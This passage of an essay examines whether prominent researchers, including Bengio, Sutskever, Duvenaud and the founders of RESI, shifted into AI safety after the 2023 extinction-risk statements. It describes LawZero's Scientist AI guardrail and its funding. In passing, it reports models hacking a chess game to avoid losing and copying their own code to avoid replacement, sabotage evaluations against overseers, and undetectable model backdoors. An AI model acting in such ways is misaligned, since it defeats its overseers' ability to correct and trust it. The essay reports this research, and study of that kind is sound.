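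Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon is a less clear case. He became known partly for methods of proving that small changes to a picture can't fool an image classifier, so his group's well-known attack on chatbots in July 2023 continued an old interest. But his advisory duties have grown a lot. He joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and chairs its safety committee, and the Government of Canada (2025) lists him as an adviser to the Alignment Project.

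In September 2023, Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director of the British taskforce that grew into the AI Security Institute. His 2016 thesis was about estimating how uncertain a neural network's predictions are, and it already discussed AI safety. Roger Grosse of Toronto published a large study with Anthropic in August 2023 on tracing a model's answers back to its training documents. Given its size, the project almost certainly began before the statement in May.

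If safety is defined broadly, hardly any of these five researchers changed subject, but most began working for or advising different organizations.

### Moving to a company

MIRI, the nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, notes that the extinction-risk statement's signers included the three most cited living AI scientists: Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that Sutskever had made controlling superintelligence his main research focus, saying such systems might arrive within the decade. He left in May 2024 and a month later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Launches Venture For Safe Superintelligence*, would put safety first while building a powerful AI system. He said he moved for the sake of safety, but a critic could fairly say that he left one company trying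 to build superintelligence to start another.

Duvenaud is a clearer case of a researcher who changed his work. He was known for neural ODEs, which describe a neural network with differential equations. In 2023 he began a long sabbatical at Anthropic, where he led a team that tested whether models could sabotage the people overseeing them. He then returned to the University of Toronto and now works on catastrophic risk, including the possibility that people gradually lose influence even if no AI system rebels.

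Boaz Barak, a Harvard theorist known for his work in cryptography and the theory of computation, joined OpenAI's safety effort in January 2024 and kept his professorship. In November 2022 he had co-written an essay arguing that AI would change the world but wouldn't take it over by out-planning everyone. He seems to have found safety work worth doing without accepting the argument about extinction. In autumn 2025 he taught a course on AI safety at Harvard.

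Joining a company, the bottom row of the table, isn't always the biggest sacrifice. A professor may give up less by joining one for a year or two than by changing subject while staying at the university, because the pay is better, the models are easier to access and the university usually holds the post open.

### Bengio and LawZero

Bengio's change of work is the most complete and the best documented. In a blog post on 7 May 2023, he sketched an "AI scientist" that would try to understand the world without acting in it. The post came out three weeks before the extinction-risk statement, so the statement can't have turned his research towards safety.

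Bengio started work on what became LawZero in the spring of 2024, after realising that public warnings weren't enough, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). He launched it as a nonprofit on 3 June 2025. In the announcement, he called it the result of "the new scientific direction I undertook in 2023" (LawZero, 2025).

Bengio has explained his reasons several times. In *Introducing LawZero*, he points to experiments in which models behaved as though they wanted to survive or win at any cost. One hacked the computer to avoid losing a game of chess. Another learned that a new version would replace it and copied its own code to where the new version would run. He also compares AI development to driving up a foggy mountain road with his children and grandchild in the car.

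In an open letter to researchers at AI companies in October 2026, Bengio (2026) gave a simpler account, in which ChatGPT made his "cognitive dissonance" too great to bear. He admitted that he had long minimised the arguments of colleagues who thought they were all building something unsafe. His case does little to support the theory that respected scientists' warnings change what other scientists do, since he carried on after reading Russell's book and changed course only after ChatGPT came out.

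Yoshua Bengio remains partly in academia. The Decoder reported at the launch of LawZero that he planned to step down as scientific director of Mila, the institute he founded, to concentrate on the new organization. He is still a full professor at the University of Montreal and an adviser to Mila, and LawZero's office is in Mila's building.

LawZero started with more than 15 researchers and $30 million. The donors included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisations, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reports that Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, which would have taken it to the end of 2026. LawZero also announced a Gates Foundation grant that August for safety benchmarks and algorithms.

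In February 2026, LawZero began a campaign to raise enough money for more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). By July it had about 40 staff. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that he could see it reaching 100 within a year and well over 300 eventually.

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany together committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). That maximum is roughly six times what the whole Alignment Project awarded to its 60 projects. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office and for dedicated computing in Canada.

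LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from government pressure, but two governments are now set to be by far its largest backers. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the investment as a way to strengthen "Canada’s sovereign AI capacity", which is a different goal from preventing extinction. Another country might not have offered as much to a less famous professor with the same idea.

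### What Bengio works on now

LawZero's project is called Scientist AI. Bengio thinks that both stages of training an ordinary chatbot, first on human writing and then on human judgments, can produce goals nobody intended. A system that imitates people may pick up their drive to survive, and one rewarded for its effect on people has an incentive to manipulate them. Scientist AI is supposed to make predictions without preferring any outcome.

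*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work. LawZero would first relabel the training data. For instance, a web page saying that the Moon landing was faked would become a record that a certain person claimed this on a certain date. LawZero would label as facts only things like direct measurements, completed computations and proved statements.

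A neural network called the Predictor would learn from these records to estimate the probability that any statement is true given all the data, which statisticians call a Bayesian posterior. Its developers would never adjust it based on what happened after someone used a prediction. For hard questions, a second component would generate intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor would estimate their probabilities too.

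The most immediate use is as a guardrail on other companies' AI agents. The Predictor would compare the odds of a specified harm if the agent acts with the odds if it doesn't. If, to use invented numbers, running a command raised the chance of a serious data leak from 0.001% to 0.1%, the odds would be about 100 times higher and their natural logarithm would rise by about 4.6. The guardrail would block the command if its threshold were below 4.6.

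Bengio and Richardson's team also prove a safety result. A Predictor would have to underestimate harm across many questions in a coordinated way to get harmful actions past its own guardrail. They argue that training is unlikely to produce such a pattern by accident, because these patterns are very rare among the networks training might start from and training never rewards them directly.

The proof depends on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous Predictors are. It doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and the guardrail can miss a hazard that isn't evident in the data. The paper specifies what the relabelling has to achieve but doesn't give a finished method for it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

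Bengio changed the purpose of his research more than he changed his expertise. Before 2023 he had been trying to add slow, deliberate reasoning to the quick intuitions of neural networks, and the Predictor and its helper have a similar division of labor.

He has also brought others with him. Ten of the paper's 16 authors list LawZero as an affiliation, including Adam Oberman, a McGill mathematician known for numerical methods for differential equations. LawZero also hired Philippe Beaudoin, a former Google engineer and co-founder of the Montreal company Element AI, as a senior research director. It said he joined because he was convinced that technology should serve human flourishing.

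### The cryptographers

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a website by September 2026. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the Turing Award for her work in cryptography; Vinod Vaikuntanathan, another eminent cryptographer; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it.

RESI's founders want to repeat in AI safety what happened in their own subject, cryptography. RESI describes early encryption as a cycle in which people invented a scheme, others broke it and somebody patched it. Cryptographers escaped this cycle by defining exactly what "secure" meant and then building schemes that provably met the definition under stated assumptions. The founders consider red-teaming useful but think it has the same limit as the old way of testing ciphers, because it can find failures but can't show that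 none remain.

The comparison with cryptography may make the problem look easier than it is. A cryptographer can define security as an attacker's inability to learn anything useful about a message. It is much harder to write down everything that people would not want a superintelligence to do. RESI's founders know this, and the results they hope for include proofs that something is impossible.

It isn't clear how far each founder has shifted their research toward safety. Kalai changed employer, but he already worked on safety. Goldwasser was advising the Alignment Project in July 2025 and founded an institute about a year later. She and Vaikuntanathan were also interested in machine learning before the public statements. In 2022 they and two colleagues proved that a company training a model for a client could hide a back door in it that no efficient test would detect. RESI has not yet chosen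 the leaders and topics of its working groups, so nobody can yet say whether safety will become the two cryptographers' main research area.

RESI says it exists because AI is rapidly advancing and spreading through medicine, finance and defence, and there is a "limited window" before the design of these systems becomes hard to change. The founders don't credit Hinton, Bengio or the extinction-risk statement in that explanation. Their donation page, *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*, likewise promotes the scientific plan.

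RESI wants people to share ideas early instead of racing to publish, so it also promises to protect the credit and careers of its junior researchers. Unlike a Turing laureate, a postdoctoral researcher who needs a job can't risk working that way.

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute faces a similar problem. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, announced the same September that he was co-founding it. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute will bypass peer review to get ideas out quickly. Tsimerman will be its scientific director, and his own reputation is safe whatever he publishes.

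### What moved them

Bengio cites ChatGPT as his reason, RESI's founders cite the pace of AI, and OpenAI said Sutskever changed focus because superintelligence might arrive soon. None of them says a list of signatures changed their plans. This is only moderately strong evidence, because scientists like to think they respond to facts, and few would admit to following a fashion or a famous colleague.

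The statements could also have helped in ways that researchers who changed their work wouldn't mention. Goldwasser might have worried about AI anyway, but found it easier to recruit co-founders or tell donors what the institute was for once professors could talk about "superintelligence" without sounding eccentric.

Theorists likely had another reason to change their work. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Number theorists who see a machine prove things their colleagues couldn't can conclude without Hinton's warnings that it may soon outthink people, and they may also wonder how much longer anyone will need their old work.

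The dates only partly fit this explanation. The most celebrated results came in October and November, after Tsimerman and the founders of RESI had made their plans, though models had been improving rapidly at mathematics for some time before that. Better models also make it easier to change subject. RESI intends to use them throughout its research, including to look for flaws in its definitions and to write and check proofs, so a newcomer needs fewer years of specialised practice than in 2023.

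Funding may also explain why some senior researchers changed their work. Bergemann and Morris took up alignment when the Alignment Project was offering grants for it, and researchers can start a project because of a grant without changing their views. Funding is a weaker explanation for Bengio, who could probably have raised money for almost anything.

### Plenty of beginners

Junior researchers have entered the field in far larger numbers. Transformer reports that the training programme MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, after the twentyfold rise in its applications. Yet leaders of organisations working on existential risk broadly agreed at an invitation-only summit in 2026 that AI safety was short of talent, not money.

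Both can be true if the field lacks people who can lead. A programme with twenty times as many applicants needs more mentors, and a beginner takes years to become one. One attendee of the summit argued that recruiting experienced people, who could start organisations and bring their networks, was much more important than recruiting more juniors, and that most existing fellowships served as internships for AI companies. Bengio made a similar plea in his open letter, telling researchers at those companies that LawZero and groups like it lacked "time, and people like you".

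The missing leaders may not be professors. When the summit's organisers surveyed attendees beforehand, only 15% put technical safety research among the areas that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy ranked higher. The organisers invited only people who were fairly worried about AI, so the survey is weak evidence of what computer science departments need.

Few programmes have tried to recruit senior researchers directly. Vael Gates, who interviewed AI researchers about risk in 2022, later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that offered experienced machine-learning researchers individual calls about working on safety. It would be useful to count how many of the people who took a call later published on safety, even though people who accept such a call are already curious.

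### Why a convinced professor might stay put

A professor of computer vision who found the extinction-risk statement persuasive in May 2023 might have had six doctoral students, four of them halfway through theses on video understanding, and a grant that paid for this work until 2026. She could not tell the students to start again, and her funder would expect the results she had promised.

The easiest way for a professor to change her research is to take on new students. If she applies for a safety grant in autumn 2023, she might hear the result in mid-2024 and take on a student that September. The student's first good paper might appear in 2026. So even if the statement fully convinced her, she could have published very little on safety three years later, and someone who looked only at her publications might wrongly conclude that she had ignored it.

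A senior researcher who moved from computer vision to alignment would also give up an advantage. After twenty years in vision, she knows which problems are worth attempting, which results to distrust and what reviewers will ask. In alignment, she may know less than a good second-year student. Changing subject is no longer embarrassing now that alignment is respectable, but she would still have to learn a new field.

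Switching to safety research is much harder from some fields than from others, which may explain who has moved. Cryptographers can bring their definitions and proofs, economists their theory of incentives, and Bengio his methods for reasoning about probabilities. A researcher whose main skill is making the last small gains on an image benchmark has less to bring.

Limited access to models is another deterrent. David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced systems. According to Transformer, some company employees say they have little more access than academics do, but the belief still puts people off. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no department has. Professors can do plenty of good safety research on models that anyone can download, but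 they may worry that their results won't hold for the systems people fear most.

Pay matters most for the people around a senior researcher. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. If she moves her group into alignment, companies may hire her best students before they graduate, because the students will be learning skills those companies want.

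### How someone could find out

A list of famous researchers who moved into AI safety can't show how common such moves are, because people notice the laureate who founds an institute and not the hundred professors who kept working on robotics. Conference counts can't show this either. Most people writing recent safety papers have no detectable link to the field's own organisations, but these newcomers could all be students rather than senior researchers who changed their work.

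Machine-learning papers usually list the head of the research group last. A quick check could therefore look up what the last-listed researchers on the 2025 safety papers published between 2018 and 2022, and count how many were established in another subject.

No well-known study has systematically tracked what the signers of the 2023 statements did next. A good study would start with the signers whom the Center for AI Safety labelled AI scientists and leave out those who had already published on safety or had retired. It would match each remaining signer with several non-signers of similar age, output, subfield and type of employer. It would use one definition of safety to classify everyone's papers from 2019 to 2022 and from 2024 onwards, and record new grants, thesis topics and job changes.

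Suppose that safety papers rose from 4% to 16% of the signers' output, and from 2% to 8% of the output of similar people who hadn't signed. The signers' share rose by 12 percentage points and the non-signers' by 6, so only the other 6 points of the signers' rise are specific to signing.

Even those 6 points wouldn't show that signing, or the statement itself, changed anyone's research. People chose whether to sign, and those who were already becoming worried were more likely both to sign and to change their research. Bengio, for example, would count as a striking success for the statement, although he published his new research idea before it came out. Checking that the two groups were changing their research at the same rate until 2022 would help a little, but it wouldn't account for people who were alarmed by ChatGPT that winter.

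Comparing signers with non-signers can also understate the statement's effect. The organisers wanted to influence everyone who saw the list, and if a non-signer at Toronto took up alignment because ten colleagues had signed, his change would make the difference between the groups smaller.

The Center for AI Safety may have the data for a better comparison. It gathered signatures partly through emails and personal contacts, so many researchers who might have signed presumably never got the chance. If the organisers kept their lists, someone could compare the people they invited, including those who refused, with similar people in the same departments whom they didn't invite. Invitations weren't random, because the organisers probably wrote first to people they thought sympathetic. But whether the organisers happened to have a researcher's contact details is much less closely tied to her future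 plans than her own decision to sign. The comparison would measure only the effect of being invited to sign, since everybody could read the list of signatories by the next morning.
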